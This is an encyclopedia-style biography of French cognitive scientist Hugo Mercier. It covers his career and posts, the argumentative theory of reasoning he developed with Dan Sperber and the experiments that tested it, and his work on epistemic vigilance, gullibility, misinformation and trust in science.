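# Hugo Mercier: career and work on reasoning, trust, misinformation and AI

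## Education, posts and collaborators

Hugo Mercier is a French cognitive scientist who studies how people reason and how they decide whom to believe. He works in Paris as a research director at the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national research organisation. He wrote *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, and *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) alone. By July 2026 he had also become scientific director of the AI and Society Institute, an academic institute in Paris.

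Mercier came to AI through his research on how readily people accept what they read and hear, not through computer science. He had worked on that question for more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared, and he had concluded that people are harder to fool than most of us assume. Much of the public worry about generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) concerns misinformation, meaning false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The damage that large amounts of machine-made misinformation can do depends in good part on how readily people accept it. In 2023 Mercier, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay applied his earlier conclusion to generative AI and called the fears overblown.

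On his website, Mercier sorts most of his work under two topics: what reasoning is for and how it works, and how people evaluate communication and why they produce it. He uses "reasoning" more narrowly than most people do. In *The Argumentative Theory*, a talk for the online magazine Edge, Mercier (2011) illustrates the difference with a supermarket example. A shopper who picks up the usual box of cereal has made a choice without reasoning. When the same shopper buys chocolate spread for the first time and compares prices and calories, he or she is reasoning, because the comparison involves considering reasons for choosing one jar over another. Mercier uses "intuition" for everything else the mind does to reach a conclusion.

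### First papers and the doctorate

Mercier's earliest papers belong to the classical psychology of reasoning, which studies the mistakes people make on small problems in logic or probability. The psychologist Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst, one of his first co-authors, opens his lecture slides *Du raisonnement aux inférences pragmatiques* with a famous example. Linda is 31, single, bright and outspoken, and she studied philosophy and marched against nuclear power. Participants rank how probable it is that she is a bank clerk, that she is active in a feminist movement, and that she is both. Many people rank "both" above "bank clerk", although two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether such answers show bad logic or a sensible reading of an odd question.

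Mercier's first contributions were technical. In 2007 he, Van der Henst and Ira Noveck, a specialist in how listeners go beyond the literal meaning of words, raised difficulties for the "social contract" account of reasoning. That account holds that people do better on a certain logic puzzle when it involves catching someone who breaks a social rule, because evolution equipped them to spot cheats. In 2008 he and Guy Politzer studied syllogisms in which one premise is about a single individual instead of a whole class. In *How reasoning works*, Mercier lists this paper among work unrelated to the theory that later made his name. He was already interested in evolution, though, and in 2009 he and Van der Henst edited *Darwin en tête !*, a French collection on evolution and the cognitive sciences.

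Mercier took his doctorate at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, as Sperber's student. The institute is a laboratory for philosophy and cognitive science whose parent bodies are the CNRS, the École normale supérieure (ENS) and the École des hautes études en sciences sociales, a graduate school for the social sciences. Within the ENS, it belongs to the department of cognitive studies, alongside laboratories working on perception, language and the brain, according to the Département d'études cognitives' *2025 / 2026 report* (2026). Sperber came from anthropology. According to his curriculum vitae, he entered the CNRS in 1965, worked in laboratories for African studies and ethnology, and joined the Institut Jean Nicod in 2001.

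Sperber came up with the idea that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, as Mercier has always acknowledged. He and Mercier, then his student, were presenting it together by 23 May 2008, at a colloquium on collective wisdom at the Collège de France. In *Reasoning as a Social Activity* (2008), Sperber and Mercier distinguished debate from voting and polling. They argued that voting makes little use of each voter's higher faculties, whereas people in a debate have to produce arguments and judge those of others. In 2009 they published a chapter on intuitive and reflective inference. In 2010 Sperber, as first author, Mercier and five others published "Epistemic vigilance", an article on the mental mechanisms by which people judge whether to believe what they are told. Mercier had therefore begun work on both of his long-running subjects, reasoning and trust, within a few years of his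 first publication.

### Pennsylvania and Neuchâtel

After his doctorate, Mercier held two postdoctoral posts, first in the Philosophy, Politics and Economics program at the University of Pennsylvania and then at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland, according to the RSA's undated biography, *Hugo Mercier*. He was at Pennsylvania when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published *Why do humans reason?*, his 2011 paper with Sperber and the main statement of the argumentative theory.

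Mercier's work there and just afterwards reflected the program's mix of subjects. With Cristina Bicchieri, a Pennsylvania philosopher who works on social norms, he published on self-serving bias and public justification in trust games (experiments in which one player gives money to another and hopes to get some back), and then on how norms and beliefs change. With the political theorist Hélène Landemore, he wrote about deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should debate issues as well as vote on them. According to the abstracts on the University of Pennsylvania's repository page *Mercier, Hugo*, they addressed two objections to it. One is that people change their minds mostly by thinking alone, so public discussion adds little. The other is the so-called law of group polarization, by which like-minded people become more extreme after talking together. Landemore and Mercier replied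 that both solitary thinkers and like-minded groups suffer from myside bias, the tendency to find mostly reasons for what one already thinks. They proposed discussion among people who disagree as the remedy.

In most of this work, Mercier argued from other people's data. In the Edge talk, he said that he and Sperber had so far mainly reviewed the literature "rather than trying to do our own little experiments", and he defended this as a proper job for a psychologist. He also ran four experiments with Brent Strickland, now his co-director in Paris, on how onlookers use an audience's reaction to judge an argument without relying on its content. Participants took account of the audience's motivation, expertise and size, but there was no evidence that they considered its diversity.

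Two of Mercier's reviews from 2011 made claims that still needed testing, and in effect they set out a plan for his years in Switzerland. In one, he argued that children show the same link between reasoning and argument as adults, and he called for more research on it. In the other, he argued that the skills involved in argument are universal, against claims that some East Asian cultures never developed argumentation and that people without schooling cannot follow a simple syllogism.

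Mercier was at Neuchâtel's cognitive science centre by 2012, the address he gave in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* (Mercier, 2012), a reply to a critic. Sustained testing of the theory began with a grant from Ambizione, a Swiss national scheme that lets younger researchers run their own projects. The Université de Neuchâtel's *Reasoning in its social, cultural and argumentative context* lists him as principal investigator and dates the project from 1 September 2013 to 31 August 2016.

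Mercier's collaborators varied with the topic. Fabrice Clément, who co-wrote "Epistemic vigilance", studied young children's trust in what others tell them. In *reasoning in its social cultural and argumentative context*, Mercier reported on a project then under way with Clément and Stéphane Bernard, which found that children aged three to five are more convinced by a strong argument than by a circular one. The same group then studied whether preschoolers give more weight to a dominant speaker or to one who saw what happened. Hiroshi Yama, a co-author since the earliest cross-cultural papers, helped show that discussion also improves Japanese participants' answers. Thomas Castelain ran similar experiments with an indigenous Maya population. With Emmanuel Trouche and Emmanuel Sander, Mercier studied why groups do so much better than individuals on logical tasks. They found that the gain came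 from the arguments people exchanged, not simply from the member with the right answer sounding more confident.

### Lyon, then back to Paris

Mercier already had a permanent post at the CNRS during at least part of the Swiss project. The CNRS recruits researchers through national competitions as civil servants, with lifelong posts and no obligation to teach, and places them in laboratories that it mostly runs jointly with universities. Paris Reasoning's undated notice *Hugo Mercier Joins in* describes him as on leave from the CNRS laboratory L2C2 to work in Neuchâtel as an Ambizione fellow. He must therefore have joined the CNRS before the fellowship ended in August 2016, and most likely before it began in 2013. L2C2 appears to be the Laboratoire Langage, Cerveau et Cognition (language, brain and cognition), where his old co-author Van der Henst worked. It belonged to the Institut des Sciences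 Cognitives Marc Jeannerod in Lyon.

Mercier returned to the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris between about 2017 and September 2019. His RSA biography, which mentions *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), still places him at the Marc Jeannerod institute. RISC's *Mercier* (2007), an entry in a directory for the cognitive sciences, was last updated on 18 September 2019 and lists him at the Institut Jean Nicod.

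His promotion to research director seems to have come later still. ProSocial World's *Hugo Mercier*, a version of his biography from after the move, still lists him as a research scientist, while the Institut Jean Nicod's *MERCIER Hugo* now lists him as a research director. CNRS researchers start as *chargé de recherche* (research scientist) and may rise to *directeur de recherche* (research director), a senior rank comparable to a full professorship. Holding that rank does not mean directing an institute. Promotion can take years, and Sperber spent twelve in the lower grade.

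The publication list on Mercier's site shows that Trouche became his main partner for experiments on argument during the Lyon years. Their papers include "The selective laziness of reasoning" (2016). Nicolas Claidière, who studies how culture spreads, joined them for a 2017 paper on whether arguments can carry a counter-intuitive belief from person to person. With Claidière and Helena Miton, Mercier also asked why so many societies practised bloodletting. This question is close to his others because a useless treatment that persists for centuries is hard to explain if people are good at rejecting bad ideas. Miton and Mercier wrote on obstacles to accepting vaccination in 2015, and in 2017 he published the review "How gullible are we?", three years before *Not Born Yesterday* took up the same question at book length.

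Mercier's work became more applied in Paris, where two collaborators stand out. Coralie Chevallier, who had co-written an early paper with him on spatial descriptions, now worked with him on public policy. They have published on vaccine hesitancy, on designing a carbon tax that people would find fair, and on how misperceptions shaped support for energy subsidies. In 2025 they and several colleagues reported a randomised trial of ways to reduce vaccine hesitancy among adolescents. Altay's papers with Mercier began in 2020, on rumours, vaccination messages and who gets credit for an idea. He soon became Mercier's most frequent co-author, on six of the eight articles Mercier lists for 2022. Their subjects included fake news, fears about nuclear energy and a chatbot whose answers people write in advance, and this work came before generative AI linked chatbots with misinformation in public debate.

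Mercier now co-directs two research teams. One is Evolution and Social Cognition, and he leads the other with Strickland. The Institut Jean Nicod's *Collective Intelligence* describes the second team's subject as the mechanisms that make people smarter when they reason, solve problems or make decisions together. In May 2025 Mercier, Gloria Origgi (who also co-wrote "Epistemic vigilance") and four colleagues issued a paper on how the state should fight disinformation, drawing on cognitive science. The institute lists it among its members' publications.

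### The AI and Society Institute

Mercier is scientific director of the AI & Society Institute, which was founded before he became involved. Fondation Abeona (2023), a French foundation concerned with responsible AI, announced the institute's creation on 5 December 2023 together with the École normale supérieure (ENS) and Université Paris Dauphine. Anne Bouverot, who chaired both the foundation and the board of the ENS, co-chaired the institute's steering committee with Marc Mézard, a professor at Bocconi University in Milan. The founders planned to combine public and private money, and to inform public debate and policy as well as do research. The ENS's more recent account, *The AI & Society Institute*, lists the co-founders as the ENS, Paris Dauphine, Université PSL (the federation to which both schools belong) and an association set up for the institute.

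In 2023 the institute's founders named four research areas: social justice, the future of work, the robustness and security of AI systems, and "Language, Images, and Disinformation in the Age of Generative AI". The last closely matches Mercier's work, but he does not seem to have been involved at the start. For 2025–2026 the institute regrouped its work under governance and democracy, health and sustainability, and economic and social development, and disinformation no longer has its own heading. The institute also runs an observatory on AI's environmental footprint, and it organised the official consultation of experts and civil society before the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

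École normale supérieure's *AI and Society Institute* page, last updated on 15 October 2025, does not list Mercier on the institute's steering committee. The school's *Community* page, updated on 2 July 2026, lists him on the committee as scientific director, which suggests he was appointed between those dates. Altay, by then at the University of Zurich, is one of the institute's affiliated researchers.

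### Trust in science

Mercier's own research has moved to science itself. He writes that he is now interested in "why on earth science exists", which includes both why anyone bothers to do science and why everyone else believes the results.

The second is better developed. Trust in scientists has been fairly high in most countries for decades, yet most people know very little science. If trust depended on understanding, it should be much lower. Mercier explains this with what he calls a rational impression account, which he set out in January 2026 in a talk announced as Université Paris Nanterre's *Trust in science* (2026). On this view, people are impressed by a scientific finding they come across at school or in the news, and they infer that whoever discovered it must be competent. They then forget the finding but keep the impression of competence. Someone who can no longer explain how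 astronomers measured the distance to a star may therefore still have had a good reason to trust them.

Mercier bases the account on surveys and experiments, many of them with Jan Pfänder. In 2025 they published "Trusting but forgetting impressive science" and, in another paper, reported that Americans accept basic science almost universally. Both also contributed to a survey of trust in scientists across 68 countries. The account is limited because it is mainly about competence. Someone may think climate scientists or vaccine researchers are highly capable and still suspect their motives.

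Mercier's work on why people do science is newer and more scattered. His recent papers include a study of why riddles and whodunits captivate people, another on why an appealing explanation also has to be surprising, and a history of scholarly interests from antiquity to the eighteenth century. With the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and others, he has studied the gratitude people feel towards those who inform them and the rule that credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. In these papers, science is one of several institutions for settling what is true. Mercier has also studied much stranger ones, including divination, oaths and trial by ordeal.

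## Why people reason: the work with Dan Sperber

People often reason badly when they reason alone. This is surprising if people reason in order to improve their own beliefs and decisions, as most psychologists, and a long line of philosophers before them, have assumed. A standard demonstration is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Only about one person in ten correctly chooses the E and the 7, the two cards that could break the rule. Most people choose the E and the 4, but the rule allows any letter behind an even number, so turning over the 4 cannot refute it.

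Thinking longer does not help much, because people mostly use the extra thought to justify the cards they have already picked. This is myside bias, which psychologists more often call confirmation bias. In his 2011 Edge talk, Mercier pointed out that the bias is strange if reasoning exists to give people better beliefs, as is usually assumed, because an ability with that purpose should have no such bias at all.

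Sperber solved this by dropping the assumption. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had introduced him to the idea that the mind consists mostly of mechanisms that each evolved for a specific job. In papers published in 2000 and 2001, he proposed that reasoning evolved to convince other people and to evaluate their arguments. Mercier's main contribution was the evidence. He and Sperber checked whether the theory could explain thousands of existing results from social psychology, decision making, education and political science. "Why do humans reason?" (2011) sets out the case.

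### The argument of the 2011 article

Mercier and Sperber begin with a problem that any communicating species faces. Listeners gain by learning things they could not find out alone, but speakers can gain by misleading them. If listeners were misled too often, they would stop listening and communication would end. Some animals solve this problem with signals that are hard to fake, such as a peacock's tail, which only a strong bird can grow. Very little of what people tell each other is hard to fake in this way, so listeners have to be careful whom and what they believe.

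A cautious listener who rejects whatever conflicts with her beliefs, unless it comes from someone she trusts, will reject many true claims, and the speaker will fail to get his message across. An argument helps both of them. The speaker starts from premises the listener already accepts and shows that rejecting his conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. She does not have to trust him, since she can check the connection herself. When listeners check for coherence, speakers benefit from displaying it, which in turn makes it useful for listeners to tell good arguments from bad ones.

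Mercier and Sperber claim that arguing is the main function of reasoning, not its only one. Human feet are good for both walking and running, but the flat-footed posture suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is their main function. Mercier and Sperber look for the same kind of fit between reasoning and arguing.

Mercier and Sperber base their predictions on what speakers and listeners want. Speakers trying to convince someone have no use for arguments against their own position, so they should show a strong myside bias when producing arguments. They should be just as good at finding fault with claims they oppose. Listeners lose by accepting bad arguments or rejecting good ones, so they should be demanding but fair when evaluating someone else's argument. A group whose members disagree should therefore do much better than the same people alone, because each member looks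 for reasons to support one answer and the others test them. In a 2016 review, Mercier wrote that the more opinions conflict, the more the evaluation of arguments outweighs their production, and the better the outcome.

The published evidence matched these predictions fairly well. In one experiment, groups that discussed the selection task got about 80 per cent of answers correct. Motive also made a large difference. When Dawson and colleagues (2002) replaced the letters and numbers with an unflattering stereotype about the participants' own group, more than half of the participants found the cards that could refute it, compared with fewer than one in five in the other conditions. People evidently can look for counterexamples, and do so when they want a claim to be false.

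The theory also predicts that people who expect to have to justify a choice will prefer the option they can most easily defend, even if they would enjoy another more. Christopher Hsee offered participants a large chocolate in the shape of a cockroach or a smaller, cheaper one in the shape of a heart. Sixty-eight per cent chose the cockroach, although more than half thought they would enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easy to cite as reasons, whereas disgust at a chocolate's shape sounds silly.

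One well-known result fits the theory less well. In 1979 Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with almost identical methods and opposite conclusions. Both groups rated the study they disagreed with as much worse, which seems to show biased evaluation where the theory predicts fairness. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had a position to defend and were producing counterarguments rather than evaluating the studies. This is plausible, since people do spend longer on arguments they dislike, mostly looking for flaws. But it also makes the prediction harder to test, because almost any unfair evaluation can be explained as producing counterarguments. The experiments Mercier ran after 2011 separate evaluating arguments from producing them more clearly.

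### How a correct argument spreads

Several of those experiments used a problem that seems to lack necessary information. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Participants can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

Most people choose "cannot be determined", because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is "yes" in either case. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

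Suppose one person in a group of four has seen this and the other three have not. The three argue that Linda's status is unknown. The fourth person can agree and ask them to consider each possibility in turn. They accept every step, and after working through both possibilities they cannot return to their old answer without contradicting themselves. They have no equally strong argument to make in return, since the fourth person already knew that the information about Linda was missing. So only the fourth person can change the others' minds, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

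Another possible explanation is that people who are right also sound more confident. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier first tested this without a speaker present. They asked 42 students in Paris to solve three short mathematical puzzles, then showed them a printed argument by an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one 40 times and switched 18 times (45 per cent). Students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one 35 times and never switched.

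They then gave the Linda problem to 215 people online. Of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39 per cent) changed their minds after reading a single argument, and 62 of those could explain why the new answer was correct. None of the 19 who had understood the problem from the start changed their answer. Confident people were no less likely to give up the wrong answer. In the more confident half, 42 per cent did so, compared with 36 per cent in the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also altered the problem so that the same argument no longer worked, and only one of 26 people with the correct answer was persuaded by it.

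In a third experiment, at Neuchâtel, participants again discussed the problem. The 98 students tackled the Linda problem alone, then in groups of three to five, and then worked alone on two new problems. After exclusions, 87 students in 22 groups remained. The share who answered the Linda problem correctly rose from 22 per cent alone to 63 per cent after discussion. In 11 groups at least one member had started with the right answer, and all 11 adopted it, although in four of them someone else was the most confident member. Three more groups worked out the answer even though no member had started with it. Later, 39 per cent of students solved both new problems alone. This shows that many had learned the reasoning, but that a fair number had agreed with the right answer without being able to apply the reasoning to new problems.

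The perfect score depends on excluding another group with a correct member, which settled on "cannot be determined", reasoning that a widower, for example, is not clearly either married or unmarried. Leaving that group out is defensible, but the choice of problem is a more serious limit. Trouche and colleagues deliberately used questions with provable answers and acknowledged that arguments might matter less on other questions. On matters of judgement, such as numerical estimates, earlier studies had found that people do give more weight to confident opinions.

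Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found the same effect in large discussion groups in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017). The surprising correct answer spread when people could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. In six studies reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked participants to estimate performance on the selection task. Participants, even specialists, underrated the gain from discussion.

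### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Group experiments cannot show directly that people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own, because the arguments differ. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) kept the argument the same by tricking people into evaluating their own as if it were someone else's.

The researchers gave 237 online participants five short logic problems and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain it. The participants then saw every problem again, with an answer and an explanation from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had originally chosen an answer they hadn't, and presented their real answer and explanation as the other participant's.

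About half the participants (53 per cent) later said they had noticed, and the researchers excluded them. Of the rest, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for invalid answers more often (66 per cent) than those for valid ones (41 per cent). In a second experiment with 174 people, the rates were similar, at 58 per cent overall, 69 per cent for invalid answers and 43 per cent for valid ones.

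The second experiment also showed how little people had questioned these arguments while writing them. The researchers first asked for a quick, intuitive answer and then for a reason. On the problem the researchers later manipulated, 141 people kept their first answer and 23 changed it. People were about as likely to drop a valid answer as an invalid one.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raised the fair doubt that the people left in the analysis might just not have been paying much attention, since those who spotted the switch tended to be the better reasoners. Inattention could explain why they missed the switch, but it does not readily explain how they told their good arguments from their bad ones. The gap in rejection rates between valid and invalid answers is stronger evidence than the overall rate, which is harder to interpret because rejecting the argument also meant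 sticking with the answer they believed was theirs. Even so, people were strict but not especially accurate judges, since they rejected roughly two in five of their own valid arguments.

### Beyond Western students

If reasoning evolved for argument, discussion should help people everywhere, including those with little schooling. Experiments by Mercier and his colleagues in Japan fit that expectation, and in 2016 Castelain and colleagues reported that argument also helped people in Maya communities in Guatemala. These results count against the idea that productive argument is a habit learned at Western universities, though studies of a few cultures cannot establish that productive argument is universal.

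Another Maya study compared how much a speaker's power and a speaker's reasons influenced young children. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) cite it as evidence that children can tell some strong arguments from weak ones even in societies where adults rarely justify their requests to them. They concede that a small child in such experiments may treat the premise as a separate piece of information rather than as a reason for the conclusion.

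### What *The Enigma of Reason* added

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber gave reasoning a second function, justification, and they now call the broader theory interactionist. People offer reasons to persuade others of a claim, but also to account for what they have done. Someone who explains why she left a party early wants the others to think well of her and to know what to expect from her in future. The same reason can serve as a justification or as an argument, and Mercier and Sperber see no clear boundary between the two uses. They also hold that people generally reach their conclusions by intuition and find the reasons afterwards.

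Mercier and Sperber also argue that reason is itself a source of intuitions, one module (a specialised mental mechanism) among many. They reject the division many psychologists make between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and corrects System 1's mistakes. Just as people recognise a face without knowing how they do it, they sense that one thing is a good reason for another. Most people find Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" convincing at once, while philosophers still dispute why it should be. The module has the narrow task of judging how well a reason supports a conclusion, but because people can have reasons about anything, from tax to chess, reason can seem like an all-purpose intelligence.

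The book also offers an explanation for the laziness in the experiments. In conversation, it makes sense to open with the first decent argument that comes to mind. If it works, the speaker doesn't need to find a better one, and if it fails, the listener will usually point out what is wrong with it. In an interview with Prosocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber said that even in groups that succeed, people's production of reasons is "still biased and lazy", and they credited the success to the evaluation of reasons.

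Adding justification helps the theory account for cases like the cockroach chocolate, where there is nobody to persuade but someone might ask for an explanation. But a theory that gives reasoning two functions can fit more results than a theory that gives it one, so each result it fits is weaker evidence for it.

### Objections and replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints commentaries alongside its main articles, and some of the best criticism came from people who liked the theory. Jonathan Evans, whose experiments had supplied much of the evidence that people reason poorly, accepted that reasoning may have evolved for argument but denied that this makes it a poor tool for thinking. He argued that a trait that evolved for one purpose can take on another, and that people clearly reason about situations they have never met. He noted that politicians have held back from using nuclear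 weapons since 1945, presumably because they foresaw the consequences. He added that people who score higher on general intelligence are better at solving new problems. The philosopher Keith Frankish suggested that even myside bias could help a lone thinker, who benefits from settled opinions and may want to have arguments ready to defend them against later doubts.

Mercier and Sperber replied that they had claimed to identify reasoning's main function, not its only one. They said that looking ahead may depend more on imagination than on finding reasons, and that if weak resolve had been a serious problem for our ancestors, natural selection would more likely have strengthened resolve directly. They also saw a clue in solitary thinking, which often resembles a debate between two speakers. A programmer designing a reasoner for solitary use would not need to build it that way.

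This defends their claim about origins, which Evans had largely granted, but is less effective against his point about what reasoning is good for now. In his 2012 reply to a critic, Mercier wrote that he and Sperber stress cases where reasoning leads people astray because only those cases can distinguish their theory from the classical view. When the best choice is also the easiest to justify, both theories predict it. He accepted that reasoning often leads to good decisions. The evidence therefore gives no reason to think that solitary reasoning is usually useless.

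Mascarenhas (2019) made a related complaint about the book. He judged the theory an important advance but not a general criticism of the psychology of reasoning, because the field had long studied much more than how people handle reasons. Mercier and Sperber replied that they had been criticizing a narrower claim, that System 2 exists mainly to correct intuitions. Their reply is fair, and it leaves much of the earlier research unchallenged, as Mascarenhas had argued.

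Another worry, which applies to evolutionary psychology in general, is that nobody can observe how reasoning evolved. Mercier and Sperber admit that archaeology can hardly show whether argument mattered in early human groups. In the Edge talk, Mercier replied by comparing reasoning to a hammer. Someone who guesses that a hammer is for driving screws can try it on a screw and find out that the guess was wrong. By 2019 he and Sperber had specified what would count against their theory, including evidence that people are deeply biased when they evaluate arguments against their own views, or that myside bias runs through all of cognition and not just reasoning.

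These answers show that the theory is testable, but not that its account of how reasoning evolved is right. Most of the evidence in the 2011 article predated it, and Mercier and Sperber conceded that other theories yield most of the same predictions. The later experiments are better tests, but they too measure how reasoning works today. Frankish's alternative, that reasoning evolved so that groups could solve problems together, would also predict that groups do well.

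Christopher Wolfe questioned whether myside bias helps people persuade. In his experiments, students writing essays showed as much of the bias when they argued for the side they disagreed with as when they argued for their own. Readers also found essays more convincing if they raised and rebutted opposing points. If the bias evolved to help people persuade, it is odd that it makes them less persuasive. Mercier and Sperber replied that writing essays is not a basic skill of argument, any more than writing novels is a basic skill of language. In conversation, the other person supplies the objections. That may well be right, but experiments on essays cannot confirm it, and Wolfe's finding remains awkward for the theory.

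Finally, groups often reason badly. Robert Sternberg cited groupthink and the polarization of like-minded groups. Mercier and Sperber attribute both to a lack of disagreement. When everyone argues for the same side, nobody tests the arguments, and each member leaves with more reasons for that side than before. A group that shares a goal can still avoid this. Their example is twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. The Quakers agreed on the aim but, Mercier and Sperber suggest, not on how to reach it, and their discussions led them to concentrate on ending the slave trade instead of demanding immediate emancipation.

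This is their most successful reply, because the same mechanism explains both good and bad discussions and lets them predict which to expect. It also limits the benefits the theory can promise from discussion. Mercier writes in *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2025) that discussion helps when group members disagree but share incentives and argue with open minds. A group working on a logic puzzle easily meets those conditions, but political opponents often don't share incentives, and friends often agree already.

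Even a genuine debate can fail to reach the right answer. Early twentieth-century geologists wrongly argued against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, a mistake Mercier and Sperber attribute to the state of knowledge at the time. In other cases someone has the right answer but cannot explain why it is right. Mercier and Sperber accept that if such failures were more common than successes, their theory "would be in trouble". Experiments with puzzles cannot settle how common such failures are in ordinary life.

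## Whom people believe: Not Born Yesterday and the studies of fake news

A listener can use an argument to check a claim without trusting the speaker, but most of what people learn from one another comes without arguments. When a colleague mentions that the trains are running late, the listener has to decide whether to believe her. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), which Mercier co-wrote, proposed that the mechanisms people use for these decisions evolved alongside human communication, because speakers can gain by misleading their listeners.

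People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others most of the time. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians don't expect strangers to collide with them, but they keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and take more care when someone looks distracted or aggressive.

### What listeners check

A good informant has to know the truth and be willing to share it, so listeners assess both competence and benevolence. Both depend on the situation. Someone may be a reliable guide to Japanese prints, but much less reliable when she is selling one. Judging every speaker on every topic takes effort, so people often fall back on general impressions. People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even when the speaker is a three-year-old. They do better with evidence about what the speaker knows and wants. Even three-year-olds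 prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before.

Listeners also check what they are told against what they already believe. Suppose Lucy says that Gil, whom you take to be a doctor, is only 22. Medical training takes years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor, and you will probably give up whichever belief you hold less firmly. The check takes little effort, because understanding Lucy's remark has already brought the relevant beliefs to mind.

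The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people automatically accept what they hear and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. His participants read definitions of supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When they were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Later experiments used statements such as "Patrick is a good father", which would tell people something even if they learned it was false, and participants no longer accepted the statements automatically.

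Sperber and colleagues were much less confident about information that spreads through a whole population. Ten people may repeat a rumour that all of them heard from the same person, and listeners tend to miss this unless it is obvious. Reputations can grow simply because everyone repeats them. They wrote that the mechanisms are "not geared to filtering information transmitted on such a large scale", although courts, professional qualifications and peer review partly make up for this. Mercier later defended a more optimistic view.

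### The case against gullibility

In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) challenged a view found from ancient Greece to Marxism and some modern social psychology, that people are strongly gullible, meaning that they accept harmful messages because they defer too much to others. He developed his answer into a book, *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Harkness (2020), who reviewed it for the website UnHerd, wrote that Mercier had looked for research to answer his critics' questions and that most of what he found was not new. Mercier also renamed epistemic vigilance "open vigilance". He told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the idea is the same, but the new name stresses that the mechanisms exist mainly to let people accept more information.

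The book's evolutionary argument starts from the same point as the theory of reasoning, that communication ends if it leaves listeners worse off too often. Mercier traces the idea to Richard Dawkins and a colleague, and compares a species that stops listening with cave animals that lose their sight. Humans rely on communication for almost everything they do, so they must gain from it on average, which would be impossible if anyone could talk them into anything.

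Mercier thinks our ancestors started out sceptical and became more open as they got better at telling good information from bad, rather than starting out believing everything and becoming more sceptical as liars became more skilful. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to where something is, because they live among animals they have little reason to trust. If our common ancestor with them was similar, humans started out sceptical too.

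The two views differ on what should happen when someone is too tired or distracted to check a claim. Exhaustion should make people credulous again if scepticism is a late addition to a credulous mind, but it should stop them changing their minds if openness depends on checking. Mercier told Wiblin that research supports the second prediction. He added that the original claims about subliminal advertising were invented, and that starving and beating American prisoners during the Korean War while making them read Mao produced almost no real converts.

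The evolutionary argument only loosely limits how often people are fooled, though, because they can gain on average and still make many harmful mistakes. Evidence is needed to find out how often they make them. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* reports that Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet.

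### Why mass persuasion mostly fails

Much of that evidence concerns attempts to change the opinions of large numbers of people. Mercier concludes in *Not Born Yesterday* that such mass persuasion nearly always fails. Medieval peasants drove priests to despair by resisting Christian teaching. Flyers and automated calls have almost no net effect on American presidential elections. Nazi propaganda, he argues, could not make Germans like the Nazis. Felix Simon, who later worked with him on generative AI, praised the book as "a nuanced antidote" to the view that everyone else is stupid.

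Open vigilance explains these failures of persuasion. Someone who sees an advertisement on the underground knows little about the advertiser's competence, suspects a conflict of interest and has no time for a proper argument. Neither trust nor reasoning can then change that person's mind, so people mostly accept messages that fit their existing views and ignore the rest.

Some advertising works, but Mercier argues that this doesn't show people are gullible. Competing brands of toothpaste or soda are often almost identical, so customers lose nothing by responding to an appealing advert, while the company may gain a great deal. The reviewer in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agreed, but noted that responding to small cues also gives manipulators an opportunity.

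Small effects can matter in politics too. *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (Borel and Rothschild, 2024), an episode of *Undark* magazine's podcast, brought together Mercier and Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge. Van der Linden pointed out that when a few percentage points decide an election, a campaign needs to mislead only a vulnerable group. Evidence that the average voter is hardly swayed does not rule that out.

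### Why false beliefs spread anyway

Mercier's main explanation is that many false ideas meet a demand, because people already find them plausible or want to justify something they are inclined to do. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, most without ever hearing of the Greek and Roman physicians usually blamed for it. The elaborate medical theories came later, to justify a practice people found intuitive.

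He explains vaccine refusal the same way. Injecting a healthy baby with something derived from a disease seems a bad idea to anyone who doesn't know how vaccines work, and some people in every society have refused. Early opponents of smallpox inoculation said they feared it would turn people into cows, while others have cited sterility, AIDS or autism. Since the reluctance persists while the stated reasons change, Mercier infers that the reluctance comes first.

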